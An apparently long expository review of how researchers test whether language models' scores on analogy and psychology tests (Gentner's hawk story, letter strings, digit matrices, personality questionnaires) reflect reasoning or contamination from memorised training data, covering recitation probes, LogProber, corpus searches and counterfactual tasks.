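In the far version of the hawk story, the right choice is the story in which Zerdia and Gagrach end up at peace. A model that had stored the item and its answer word for word would choose that story, and could also continue the hawk story from its first few lines. If someone renamed all the characters and reworded the sentences, the model might have to guess.

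If the model had kept only the answer "the first story", it would choose incorrectly when someone swapped the order of the stories, but if it had kept "the one where Gagrach promises peace", it would still choose correctly. A model that had learned a retelling would probably choose correctly however the stories were worded, but if asked for the original it might mix in details from the retelling.

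A model familiar with the format would also choose the peace story, because it could have learned that the right answer usually ends like the source, and Karla's story ends happily. A model that knew how people respond would make more errors on the far versions, but this would show only across all 18 source stories, because that knowledge wouldn't predict a particular answer to this one.

A correct choice therefore does little to separate these explanations. A good justification does little too, because later models could have learned GPT-3's justifications from the preprint. If a model can't recite the story, this is evidence against word-for-word storage but hardly any evidence against the other explanations. Even a performance gap between near and far analogies is ambiguous, because people show this gap, and so would a model that imitated people or one that relied on shared words.

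A more informative test would change the relation and keep most of the words. Suppose Karla gives the hunter feathers in return for a promise, and he later uses them to shoot her. The better match is then the story in which Gagrach conquers Zerdia, but a model relying on a stored answer would still choose the one that ends in peace. Wei and colleagues saw something similar with WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles written in pairs so that a small change reverses the answer. Models trained on one puzzle of a pair did worse on the other than on unrelated puzzles.

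This change would still not detect a model that matches endings, since the new ending matches too. Detecting such a model would require stories whose endings point to the wrong answer, or a different kind of task.

### What near-duplicates do to scores

The two middle rows of the table, on paraphrases and formats, are the hardest to predict from first principles, and the best evidence on them comes from tests of programming and logic. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for semantic duplicates, training items that word a test item differently but keep its logical core. For example, a story about a fox and a trapper would be a semantic duplicate of Karla's story if it had the same chain of events.

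Researchers searched all the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model, and 1% of its earlier training data. They found at least one semantic duplicate of every problem in one programming test, and of 76% of the problems in a harder one. Developers try to remove test items, but their filters mostly look for matching strings of text. The most effective filter caught 6.5% of these duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short narratives. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86%, both on the items they had rewritten and on the half they had left out. A related test of detective stories showed no gain, so they call the effect shallow generalisation. The lack of gain is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective stories before and after fine-tuning.

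They also tried a more realistic amount, with four rewritten versions of each copied item per 10,000 training examples. In three models, scores on the left-out items were 10 to 11 points higher than after clean training. For Olmo 3, though, more than half of that gap arose because the clean model got worse late in training. Results on other tests varied. Rewritten logic puzzles barely helped, while rewritten programming problems also raised scores on a separate programming test from 55% to 67%.

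The Hubble models, by contrast, mostly showed no gain on unseen items, plausibly because Wei and colleagues scattered bare test items through the initial training, while Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned at the end on items with worked solutions from a stronger model. If so, papers that print a story with an explanation of its answer are a greater concern than the archive of stories.

Older evidence about GPT-3 concerns whole types of task. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, compared models' performance on datasets released before and after each model's training data was collected. On the later datasets, models rarely did significantly better than a rule that always gives the most common answer. One of the models was text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3 that Webb and colleagues tested, so its success on their newly invented digit matrices is more surprising. But the study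 had only four later datasets for that model, mostly ordinary classification tasks, so it doesn't show that GPT-3 needed to have seen a format in training to succeed at it.

Ordinary training can also raise scores more than contamination does. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), adding three copies of six benchmarks to a small set of fine-tuning data raised a model's average score on them from 42% to 53%. Training on 1.2 million clean examples instead brought the average to 61%. So a large jump between two versions of a model does not by itself show that test items leaked.

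### When retrieval becomes reasoning

If training on some stories helps a model with other stories of the same kind, it is hard to say whether the model remembered or reasoned. Kambhampati's term "approximate retrieval" is meant for such cases. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) describes a language model as rebuilding a continuation word by word from everything it has trained on, whereas a database looks up a record and returns it exactly. The model can blend several texts into something new or garble a text it has seen.

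He compares this to the interview question "Why are manhole covers round?" It may have revealed something about a candidate's reasoning the first time anyone asked it, but now it mostly shows who has studied lists of interview questions. To test for this kind of retrieval, his group renamed the objects and actions in planning problems but kept the structure, and GPT-4's performance collapsed. GPT-4 is too old for the result to be strong evidence about the models of 2026, but renaming is still a good way to weaken retrieval.

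People solve problems by retrieval too. Someone who solves the radiation problem after remembering the story of the general and the fortress has retrieved a similar case, and psychologists consider this a prime example of analogical reasoning. Kambhampati accepts that recall and problem-solving are hard to tell apart in people, but his standard for reasoning is that the solver must be able to establish from first principles that a hunch is correct. This suits planning, where one can check each step, but it is too strict for analogy. The analogy with the solar system suggested that electrons revolve around the nucleus but couldn't prove it, and physicists later abandoned the idea of orbits.

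A better standard for analogy is what the solver does with the retrieved case. A model that finds Karla's story because the prompt mentions feathers, and then repeats the stored answer, is relying on what Gentner calls mere appearance. A model is reasoning by analogy if it finds a case with the same relations, matches their parts and adjusts the conclusion where the two cases differ, even if every piece came from its training data. By this standard, approximate retrieval and reasoning overlap, and the useful question is how much a model's answers depend on wording.

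*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) proposes measures of invariance, the extent to which a model's conclusions stay the same under changes that shouldn't matter. A model that always chose the peace story would be perfectly invariant, so to show analogical reasoning, its answer must also change when the relation does.

Small models do poorly on the first of these requirements. Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms in tests of four open models with between one and seven billion parameters. On three tests of everyday inference and word prediction, accuracy fell by between 16% and 28% of its original value. The models also tended to do better on items whose phrases were common in their training data. Some of the loss may be due to awkward synonyms, which would make the items harder for people too. But standard measures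 of verbatim memory did not predict which items the models got right, so a model can depend heavily on familiar wording without having memorised the test.

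## Checking whether a model has memorised a psychology test

OpenAI keeps GPT-3's training text private, so outside researchers have to look for signs of memorisation in the model's behaviour. They can ask it to recite an item, measure how much probability it gives to the item's wording, or compare its scores on old and new tests. If a model's developers publish the training data, researchers can also search it. All of these methods miss some kinds of memorisation, and several can suggest memorisation where there is none.

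### Asking GPT-3 to recite the items

Webb and colleagues used the most direct method, giving GPT-3 part of an item or asking it about the test, and looking for any sign that it knew the rest.

| Material | What they tried | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Four sets of verbal analogies | Gave only the first pair, such as love : hate, for GPT-3 to complete | No sign of memory |
| Gentner's stories | Gave part of a story to continue | No sign of memory |
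| Letter strings | Asked GPT-3 to describe such problems or give examples | No sign that it knew of them |
| Radiation problem | Looked for knowledge of the 1980 study | It gave the year and the journal, but showed no memory of the details of the analogy |
| Gumball task | Looked for knowledge of the 1984 study | No sign that it knew the study or its materials |

They don't report the prompts, the number of attempts, or how much overlap they would have counted as evidence of memorisation. The number of attempts matters because a model's output varies between attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of reciting an item on each attempt, ten attempts will all fail about 90% of the time.

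The probe for verbal analogies is also weak because the prompt doesn't identify the test that the pair comes from. After "love : hate", a model could continue with "hot : cold" as sensibly as with "rich : poor". The training data may also have contained the items as spreadsheet rows, in which case the model might not reproduce them from a prompt with colons.

The story probe gave the most informative of these results. Few texts other than Gentner's are likely to begin with an old hawk named Karla at the top of a tall oak tree, so if GPT-3 had continued with a hunter whose arrows had no feathers, memory would have been almost the only explanation. GPT-3 did not continue the story that way.

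The letter-string probe tests whether the model knows the format, not whether it has memorised particular items. Li and Flanigan asked the same version of GPT-3 to produce training examples for 16 standard classification tasks, and it did so for 13. That success makes its failure with letter strings stronger evidence that it was unfamiliar with the format.

But the 13 tasks included two of the four whose datasets came out after GPT-3's training data ended. Li and Flanigan suspect that the makers of such datasets tested them on GPT-3 before release, as the makers of one say they did, and that OpenAI then trained on what they typed. GPT-3 may also have made up plausible examples, since Li and Flanigan didn't require a match with the real ones. If so, success on this kind of probe is poor evidence of contamination.

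Li and Flanigan also tried a stricter test, using a dataset called Spider in which a model turns a question into a database query. They left the names of the tables and columns out of the prompt and counted how often a model still produced the dataset's exact query. Models with more exact matches also wrote more accurate queries when they were given the names, with a correlation of 0.88 across the 12 models. Li and Flanigan take this as strong evidence that contamination raised the scores. However, a more capable model would probably do better on both measures, because it could guess likely names from the question more easily. An exact match is much more convincing when it includes something nobody could guess, such as the name Gagrach.

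### How much a negative result should count

Bayes' rule shows how far a failed probe should change someone's mind. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that an item was in the training data. A probe catches 30% of contaminated items and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. If it finds nothing, the probability of contamination is now:

(0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.35 / 0.84 ≈ 0.42

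The negative result lowered the estimate only from 0.50 to 0.42. A positive result would have raised it to about 0.94, because the probe rarely flags clean items. If the probe had a false-alarm rate of 20%, a positive result would have raised the estimate only to 0.60.

With such a weak probe, the starting estimate matters more than the result. A negative result would lower an estimate of 0.1 to about 0.07, and an estimate of 0.9 to about 0.87. Webb and colleagues thought that GPT-3 was unlikely to have trained on the stories, while Lewis and Mitchell thought that GPT models probably had. They could all accept that GPT-3 failed to continue the stories and still disagree about that.

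More probes help if each can detect memorisation that the others miss. Three independent negative results would lower the estimate in the example from 0.50 to 0.27. But if the model had learned the hawk story only in French, three English prompts might be no better than one.

The 30% figure matters most when interpreting a negative result, and Webb and colleagues had no estimate of it for GPT-3. They could have estimated it roughly by running the same probes on texts that GPT-3 had certainly trained on, such as obscure Wikipedia articles. If GPT-3 couldn't continue those either, its failure to continue the hawk story would be very little evidence that it hadn't trained on the story.

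### Reading familiarity from token probabilities

Asking a model to recite a test item discards information about the probabilities it assigns to words. A model might give the correct next word a probability of 0.4, which could be far higher than if it had never seen the text, and still write a different word. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) designed a method, *LogProber*, that uses the probabilities themselves. Their fine-tuning runs described earlier, on questions alone and on answers alone, tested this method.

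LogProber takes the text of a question, without its answer, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each token. Suppose an unfamiliar ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.2 at every token. Each token lowers the total by about 1.6, so it reaches −16 and is still falling. If the model instead recognises the sentence after three tokens and gives each of the rest a probability of 0.99, the total drops to −4.8 and then stays almost level, ending at −4.9. The 2024 version of the method fits a curve to this running total:

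f(x) = −A(1 − e^(−Bx))

Here x is the position in the question and f(x) is the total so far. A is how far the total falls before it levels off, and B is how quickly it levels off. A memorised question should have a small A and a large B.

The researchers tested this on the original seven-billion-parameter Llama model, using seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test and seven new ones with the same structure. In one new puzzle, a scarf and a hat replaced the bat and ball. When they fine-tuned the model on the new puzzles with their answers, the average of log A fell from 2.09 to −1.38 and the average of log B rose from −0.43 to 3.50.

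They later replaced the two numbers with one, the Safe Score, which is the logarithm of an area under the curve. They treat an item that scores below 1 as probably contaminated. The old puzzles averaged −0.40 and the new ones 2.64, so the method separated them clearly. But they chose the threshold of 1 from their own experiments, and other models or kinds of text may need a different threshold.

Yax and colleagues look at the question rather than the answer, because a model can be confident in an answer it has memorised or one it has worked out. A model asked for the next character in 17817817817817817 will very probably answer 8, but it can get that from the pattern without having seen the question before. Another method, CDD, samples several answers from a model and treats very similar ones as a sign of contamination. On analogy tests, this would wrongly flag a model that reasons well,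 because a model that applies the relation between "love" and "hate" to "rich" should answer "poor" every time.

LogProber looks only at the question, so it can't detect when a model has learned only the answer, and it missed the answer-only training. It did report contamination after the question-only training, although that training had not helped the model answer.

The probes that Webb and colleagues used have the same limitation. Asking GPT-3 to continue the hawk story tests whether it has memorised that story, not which of two other stories matches it. Even in the verbal probe, GPT-3 has to produce "rich", which is part of the question, before it can produce the answer, "poor". The version they tested had been fine-tuned on prompts paired with good responses, and developers often train a model only on the responses at this stage. If OpenAI's examples had included the story comparisons,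 GPT-3 could have learned the right choices and still failed every probe.

There is no evidence that they did, and a collection of example prompts is unlikely to contain Gentner's stories. In initial training, the model learns from the question as well as the answer, so probes that use the question are better suited to detecting items from that stage.

Webb and colleagues could probably have run something like LogProber, because they were already reading the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to answer options they supplied. Many companies don't let users see these probabilities for their chat models. Yax and colleagues suggest estimating them by sampling each token many times, but this takes much more computation.

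LogProber would suit story analogies better than four-term analogies or letter strings. The stories are long enough for the curve to level off, and researchers could write new stories of the same length and style for comparison. A four-term analogy has too few words for a clear curve. Letter strings would probably cause false alarms, because a run such as "i j k l" is predictable to any model that has learned the alphabet.

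### Searching the training data

When developers publish their training data, researchers can search it for the test items. Li and Flanigan did this for Alpaca and Vicuna, two early chat models with small, public sets of fine-tuning data. They wrote a search pattern for each task and checked the matches by hand. This would be impossible for the hundreds of billions of tokens in a model's initial training.

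For example, they found eight examples of a sentiment task in Alpaca's data, and 33 examples of a task about whether one sentence implies another in Vicuna's. They then compared both models with the Llama model they were built on. Scores had risen in five of the six cases where the search found examples, but in only four of the 18 where it found none. This supports their view that even a few examples can help. But the largest gain, 24.2%, was on a task with no matching examples, so other parts of the fine-tuning could also change scores a great deal.

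A match in the training data is the most direct evidence of contamination, but a failed search is weaker evidence that there was none. A search can miss an item because its words may be separated by commas, tabs or colons. Li and Flanigan couldn't find a specific search pattern for four of the 16 tasks. Spiesberger and colleagues found that ordinary text searches also miss most paraphrases.

Neither Webb and colleagues nor Lewis and Mitchell report searching an open corpus for the analogy items. Such a search couldn't show whether GPT-3's training data contained the items, but it could show whether web text collected in the same period tends to include them. The stories would be easy to look for, because hardly any document would mention Gagrach unless it quoted the hawk story. The searcher would need to check the date of each match, since some could come from the preprint by Webb and colleagues,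 which prints the story in full.

The verbal analogies would be harder to check because the words "love", "hate", "rich" and "poor" appear together in many documents that have nothing to do with analogy tests. A better method would be to look for documents that contain several items from the same set, such as both love : hate :: rich : poor and drive : car :: burn : wood.

### Comparing scores before and after the cut-off

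If a test came out after a model's training data ended, the model ordinarily can't have trained on it. Researchers can therefore compare a model's scores on tests from before and after that date. If the two sets of tests are equally hard, a large drop on the newer ones suggests that the older scores were partly due to contamination.

Li and Flanigan, who found that models rarely beat a simple baseline on the newer datasets, tried to account for differences in difficulty. They removed tasks known to be hard for language models, such as a set of mathematical word problems. They also checked how well models did after fine-tuning on each remaining task, and found no relation between these scores and the year the dataset was released. So the newer datasets don't seem to have been harder in general, though they could still have been harder for a model without fine-tuning.

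Li and Flanigan also compared two successive versions of GPT-3. The later one did better on datasets from before 2021 but worse on those from 2021 onwards. If OpenAI's fine-tuning had made the model better at following instructions in general, scores should have risen on both. They conclude that the fine-tuning was specific to some of the older datasets.

They think searches and recitation tests give few false alarms but miss many cases, while the comparison by date misses few cases but easily gives false alarms. Their own recitation test may give more false alarms than they think, because GPT-3 produced examples for two of the four tasks released after its cut-off.

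This method is hard to apply to the older analogy tests. Sternberg and Nigro published theirs in 1980 and Jones and colleagues published theirs in 2022, but the Jones items may have been online before then. The two sets also test different relations. Sternberg and Nigro's includes opposites and synonyms, while a third of the Jones items are about causes, such as drought : famine. A model could score lower on the Jones set just because causal analogies are harder.

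A better comparison would use new items written to match the old ones, as Yax and colleagues did with the scarf and hat. Researchers could first give both sets to people to check that the items are equally hard. If they kept the new items private, they could also test successive models on both sets. If scores rose much faster on the public items than on the private ones, contamination would be a likely explanation.

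### Personality questionnaires

Personality questionnaires are all over the web, so they can be used to check what these methods find when a model has very likely seen the test. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* used four, covering personality, values, moral judgement and "dark" traits such as narcissism.

In one task, the researchers gave a model only the questionnaire's name and an item's number, and asked it for the item. They scored the answer by how close its meaning was to the original, so a paraphrase would count. In another task, they removed the most important word from an item and asked the model to supply the missing word. They also asked models which trait each item measures, and told them to answer so as to reach a particular score.

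| | Closeness of recalled item | Missing word supplied | Matching items to traits (1 is perfect) | Average distance from target score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 79% | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.46 | 64% | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.33 | 41% | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.16 | 33% | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Average of 21 models | 0.31 | 39% | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| Comparison | 0.32 for a plain description of the trait | No clean baseline | About 0.2 for guessing among five traits | 1.73 or 2.17 for random answers, depending on the scale |

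For most models, the averages in the first column don't support the paper's description of contamination as strong for the two most popular questionnaires. The average model's attempt to recall an item was no closer to the original than a description of the trait would have been. GPT-5 did much better, and it supplied the missing word 79% of the time. This is hard to explain by guessing, because the missing word in an item such as "I see myself as someone who is reserved" could be almost any trait.

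The last two columns are weaker evidence of memorisation, because anyone who understands the word "extraversion" can tell that an item about being reserved measures it and work out how an extravert would answer. Like methods that treat a confident answer as a sign of contamination, these tasks can't distinguish a model that has seen the questionnaire from one that only understands the words.

The recall task can also fail to detect memorised items, because it requires the model to link each item to its number. Llama 3.1 70B scored only 0.10 on this task, although Cooper and colleagues found that it could recite almost all of *1984*. It may have memorised many of the items but not their order.

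Models showed more contamination on the questionnaires that are easier to find online. The verbal analogies and stories are probably less widespread than any of the four questionnaires, so even GPT-5 might recall less of them.

### Famous experiments

Researchers were worried about memorised materials before the analogy dispute began. Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave the model 12 classic puzzles, each a short description of a situation followed by a question. It got six right, and on the other six it made mistakes that people commonly make. They warned that the training data had probably included these puzzles or similar ones.

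GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer to all three Cognitive Reflection Test questions it was asked. It said, for example, that the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs 10 cents, though the right answer, 5 cents, was surely on many web pages by then. These mistakes don't rule out memorisation, because texts about a famous puzzle often describe the usual mistake as well as the correct answer. So contamination doesn't guarantee a high score, and it could even make a model look more human if the model learns people's errors from those texts.

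Binz and Schulz also made small changes to some of the puzzles. In Wason's card task, the solver must choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. When the cards were in the order A, K, 4, 7, GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7. When the order was 4, 7, A, K, it chose A and K. Both times it chose A and whichever card came last, which suggests that it wasn't applying the rule. But one response to each version isn't enough to tell whether GPT-3 had memorised the usual layout or generally tended to choose the last card.

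For the rest of their study, they used new computer-generated problems, which GPT-3 could not have memorised. GPT-3 did better than people at choosing between two slot machines with unknown payouts, but failed badly at a causal reasoning task. It could therefore do well on some new problems, as it did on the new digit matrices in the UCLA study.

In their commentary *Probing the psychology of AI models*, Shiffrin and Mitchell (2023) welcomed this use of psychological methods as a first step. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models*, Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023) repeated the warning that models might be reporting what people had written about the experiments.

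A model that recognises an experiment's design could reproduce the published result even if the experiment has been rewritten. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, people judge the length of lines after hearing several others give an obviously wrong answer, and many go along with the group. An experimenter can give a model Asch's original task and a new task with the same structure, each with and without naming Asch in the prompt. If the model conforms only on the original task, it probably depends on familiar wording. If it conforms on both tasks but only when the prompt names Asch, it may be reproducing the published result.

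The same design could test whether GPT-3's human-like pattern of errors on analogies was an imitation. Researchers could present the original stories and new ones, with and without a sentence saying that they come from a study of near and far analogies. If the gap between near and far analogies appeared only with that sentence, imitation would be the likely explanation. But the sentence might also change the answers because it gives a clue about what to look for. To check this, researchers could also name the wrong experiment and see whether the answers shift towards that experiment's published result.

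## Altered letter strings and digit matrices

Researchers can also alter a problem so that it needs the same reasoning but looks unlike anything common in the training data. Memory of the original should then no longer help. A model that finds the relation and applies it should do about as well on both versions, but one that has stored the answers, or has learned a procedure that suits only the usual form, should do worse on the altered version.

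### The method and its measure

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) set out this approach in *Reasoning or Reciting?* and called the altered problems counterfactual tasks. They kept each task's procedure but changed the background conditions under which it runs. For example, 38 + 25 is 63 in base ten and 64 in base nine, but in both cases one adds the columns and carries. Their 11 tasks also included chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and a version of the programming language Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero. GPT-4 and three other models did consistently worse on the altered versions, though usually better than chance.

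A model can fail an altered problem because it misinterprets the new condition. Wu and colleagues therefore added comprehension checks, much simpler questions that depend on that condition. For base nine, they asked which number follows a given one (10 follows 8). If a model passes the check but still fails the task, misinterpretation is a less likely explanation.

It is harder to ensure that the altered problem is no more difficult than the original. A musician asked for a note of a familiar tune in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. Wu and colleagues accept that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. They tested only models, but conjectured that people could handle the altered tasks given enough time.

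Later researchers gave original and altered problems to people as well, so one can subtract the human drop from the model's:

excess drop = (model's original score − model's altered score) − (people's original score − people's altered score)

If a model falls from 80% to 50% and people fall from 70% to 60%, the excess drop is 20 percentage points. An excess drop of zero means that both scores fell by the same amount. The measure is uninformative when scores start near zero, because they have little room to fall. It also corrects only for difficulty that people and models share. Much of the argument about analogies concerns changes that may be trivial for a person but awkward for a program that reads text as a sequence of tokens.

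### The scores on the original problems

In the 2023 study, GPT-3 did better than the UCLA students on both letter strings and digit matrices. Webb and colleagues report the differences as odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. GPT-3's odds on the letter strings were 1.76 times the students'. If the students had got half the problems right, GPT-3 would have got about 64% right. On the matrices, the ratio was 1.88 when GPT-3 and the students wrote out their answers and 6.27 when they chose from a set of options. The students' scores varied a lot, and the best students solved every matrix.

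GPT-3 also tended to do worse on the problems that students found hard. In Webb and colleagues' study, each extra difference between source and target, such as doubled letters or reversed order, roughly halved GPT-3's odds of a right answer and cut the students' odds by about a third. GPT-3's accuracy correlated with the students' at 0.70 across 41 subtypes of letter-string problem and at 0.39 across 32 subtypes of matrix problem.

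Even in this study, GPT-3's score depended somewhat on presentation. It did worse on letter strings when the prompt lacked the line "Let's try to complete the pattern", or when the problem was written as a full sentence, though its score stayed within the normal range for students.

### A shuffled alphabet

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, altered the letter strings by widening the step from one letter to two, so that a b c d changes to a b c f. They also shuffled the alphabet, so that it began x y l k w, and printed the new order above the problem.

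Hodel and West tested the same version of GPT-3 on 50 problems of each of six types, and compared it with 121 students at the University of Washington. When they combined the shuffled alphabet with the wider step, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types: extending a sequence, replacing the last letter with a later one, replacing the first letter with an earlier one, and correcting a letter that is out of place. It did about as well as before on removing a repeated letter and on sorting. Hodel and West point out that these two types don't require producing a new letter from the alphabet.

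The students did about as well on the altered problems as on the originals. Before Hodel and West ran this part of the study, Webb had objected that people would probably find the altered problems much harder too, but he was wrong. The excess drop on the four types must therefore be large, though Hodel and West give most of their scores only in charts.

Their comprehension check is less convincing. They gave GPT-3 problems using the shuffled alphabet with steps of one letter, and it kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on every problem type except replacing the first letter. But this check required solving a full analogy problem, while Wu and colleagues asked a simple question about the new condition. A model that keeps only a third of its accuracy may have misunderstood the alphabet, or understood it and failed to use it.

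Hodel and West also question the comparison with people. They argue that if adults beat children at these puzzles, nobody would conclude that children can't reason by analogy. They use the students' scores only to show that the altered problems are fair. The same objection applies to using the excess drop to judge whether a model can reason. The drop is better suited to measuring how much a model depends on the usual form of a problem.

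Reliance on familiar examples could also explain why GPT-3 tends to do worse on the problems people find hard. People write down fewer solutions to those problems, so a model would have fewer examples to rely on.

### Alphabets with some letters moved

Lewis and Mitchell reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, making seven different alphabets for each number, and also made alphabets out of symbols. They recruited 263 people online to solve 14 problems each, and tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They tried three prompts on the models and kept Hodel and West's, which produced the best scores.

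To check comprehension, Lewis and Mitchell asked the models which letter comes just after or just before a given one. GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly. It named the previous letter correctly 97% of the time when one of the two letters was out of its usual place, and every time in the symbol alphabets. GPT-3 named the next letter correctly 82% of the time when a letter was out of place. They could not test GPT-3 on the previous letter because the model was no longer available.

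The table gives average accuracy over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one.

| | No generalisation | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3 | 48.8% | 33.3% | 19.4% | 16.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0% | 17.5% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 27.1% | 21.9% | 19.5% |

On the simplest problems, people beat GPT-4 by 30 points, but they were also ahead of all three models on the ordinary alphabet, so this gap doesn't measure the excess drop. The excess drop can't be calculated exactly because Lewis and Mitchell chart the scores for each alphabet without printing the numbers. But people's accuracy on these problems stayed fairly level across the alphabets while the models' accuracy fell, so the excess drop must be close to the models' full drop.

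The harder problems are less informative. People and models did poorly on problems with three generalisations in every alphabet, so altering the alphabet could lower accuracy only a little.

The models' performance fell furthest on the symbol alphabets. Some of that drop may be due to the choice of problems. There were only 40 of the simplest symbol problems, and all of them asked for a successor or predecessor, two of the types that GPT-3 failed in Hodel and West's study. The letter alphabets had all six types.

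Lewis and Mitchell also sorted a sample of wrong answers. About 39% of people's errors followed a different rule that fitted the example, such as the literal answer i j k e, compared with 22% of GPT-4's errors and 6% of GPT-3's. Both models sometimes used the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt, which very few people did. This mistake involves memory, since the models had learned the usual order of the letters so well that it interfered with using the new order. But they could have learned the normal order from any text that contains the alphabet, without seeing an analogy test.

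### Moving the blank in a digit matrix

Lewis and Mitchell tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 301 people on the digit matrices. Each person solved ten problems, and both the people and the models had to write out their answers. In one altered version, the blank could be in any of the nine cells instead of always at the bottom right. In another, symbols replaced the digits.

| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols for digits | Excess drop, blank moved | Excess drop, symbols |
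|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% | 38.9 points | 1.2 points |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% | 38.9 points | 0.7 points |

When the blank moved, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 33.3 points and people's rose by 5.6, a difference of 38.9 points. With symbols, GPT-4 lost 1.8 points and people lost 1.1, a difference of 0.7. If all the answers are treated as independent, the published confidence intervals give each GPT-4 figure a margin of between four and five points either way. The difference for the moved blank is therefore far too large to be due to chance, while the difference for symbols is indistinguishable from zero.

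People may have improved because some of the moved blanks are easier to fill. In a row such as 3, ?, 7, the solver sees both ends of the progression, whereas 3, 5, ? requires them to continue it. Different people solved the original and altered problems, so the group given the moved blanks may also have been better at the task.

The symbol version leaves out problems in which digits rise or fall, since symbols have no natural order. Webb and colleagues found that these problems are hard for both people and GPT-3. Leaving them out probably made the symbol set a little easier and hid a small drop in accuracy caused by using symbols. In Lewis and Mitchell's breakdown by problem type, the models did slightly worse on the logic problems, and people did worse on problems with three rules.

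Failing to find the blank doesn't seem to explain why the models did worse when it was moved. Lewis and Mitchell showed each model a simple matrix nine times, with the blank in a different cell each time, and asked where it was. GPT-4 found it all nine times and GPT-3.5 six times. If finding the blank were the main problem, GPT-4 should have lost much less accuracy than GPT-3.5 when the blank was moved, but both lost 33.3 points.

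### Does a shuffled alphabet require counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied to the letter-string findings in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025). They argue that a solver has to convert each letter of a shuffled alphabet into its position, which requires counting, and that language models are known to count badly. On this view, GPT-4 failed at the preliminary step of counting rather than at analogy.

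Lewis and Mitchell disagree that the solver needs the letters' positions. Their example uses Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet: if b f z t changes to b f z n, what does p d i c change to?

A solver who counts would number the letters from x = 1 to e = 26. Then b f z t is 6 7 8 9 and b f z n is 6 7 8 10, so the last number goes up by one. The target, p d i c, is 21 22 23 24, so the answer should be 21 22 23 25, which is p d i s.

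A solver who uses succession would see in the printed alphabet that n comes right after t. They would then find c, take the letter right after it, and also answer p d i s, without needing to know that c is the 24th letter.

Counting matters a little more with the wider step. If q a h v changes to q a h m, the solver has to notice that one letter, g, lies between v and m. For the target k w b f, they then skip z and replace f with t. This requires counting to two at most, and the solver still doesn't need to know any letter's numerical position in the alphabet.

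Webb and colleagues tested their explanation by letting GPT-4 write and run code. Without code, it solved 21.7% of the problems. With code, it did about as well as the 196 people in their comparison groups, even though they didn't tell it to use code or suggest that positions mattered. When they told the same system not to use code, it solved only 22.5%, so the improvement came from running code. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step without code helped somewhat, but it still did much worse than people.

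They also asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet. For intervals between −2 and 2, it was right 10.8% of the time, which is worse than random guessing within that range.

This result is compatible with GPT-4's near-perfect score on Lewis and Mitchell's comprehension checks, because GPT-4 could name the letter after c without being able to measure the distance between two letters. But poor counting doesn't explain why GPT-4 fails problems that can be solved by naming the next letter, so Lewis and Mitchell have the better argument for steps of one letter. The comparison is imperfect, since the two teams used different versions of GPT-4, and even the most disordered of Lewis and Mitchell's letter alphabets kept six letters in their usual positions. Answering the comprehension check is also easier than spotting the relation, finding the new letter and writing out the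 whole string in one go.

Lewis and Mitchell add that counting defeats the purpose of letter-string puzzles. Hofstadter and Mitchell had ruled out arithmetic facts about letters, such as t being 11 places after i. That rule establishes what the puzzles should measure, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 has to count to solve them.

The experiment with code is still good evidence that GPT-4 could find the rule. The code supplied the letters' positions and did simple sums, but GPT-4 decided what to compute and applied the change to the target. Stored answers can't explain this well. GPT-4's training data ran to December 2023 and could have included Hodel and West's problems, so Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in the preprint of their reply, also tested it on a shuffled alphabet of their own. It did almost as well.

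However, the code turned an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one, a series of numbers. Webb and colleagues compare this to the way people solve a hard problem by restating it in terms they know, which is one of the main uses of analogy. That is a reasonable defence of the model and code together, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 alone could apply a general idea of "next" to any ordered list.

The results for each problem type support parts of both arguments. In the preprint, GPT-4 with code solved all 20 problems that involved extending a string or replacing its last letter by a step of one. When extending a string took a step of two, it got nine out of ten wrong. It had used code to measure the step only in the one it got right, which fits the counting explanation. But it also got all 20 problems with an out-of-place letter wrong, even with code. Better counting wouldn't have changed that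 score, though 16 of the answers followed another valid rule, so they are poor evidence that it couldn't reason.

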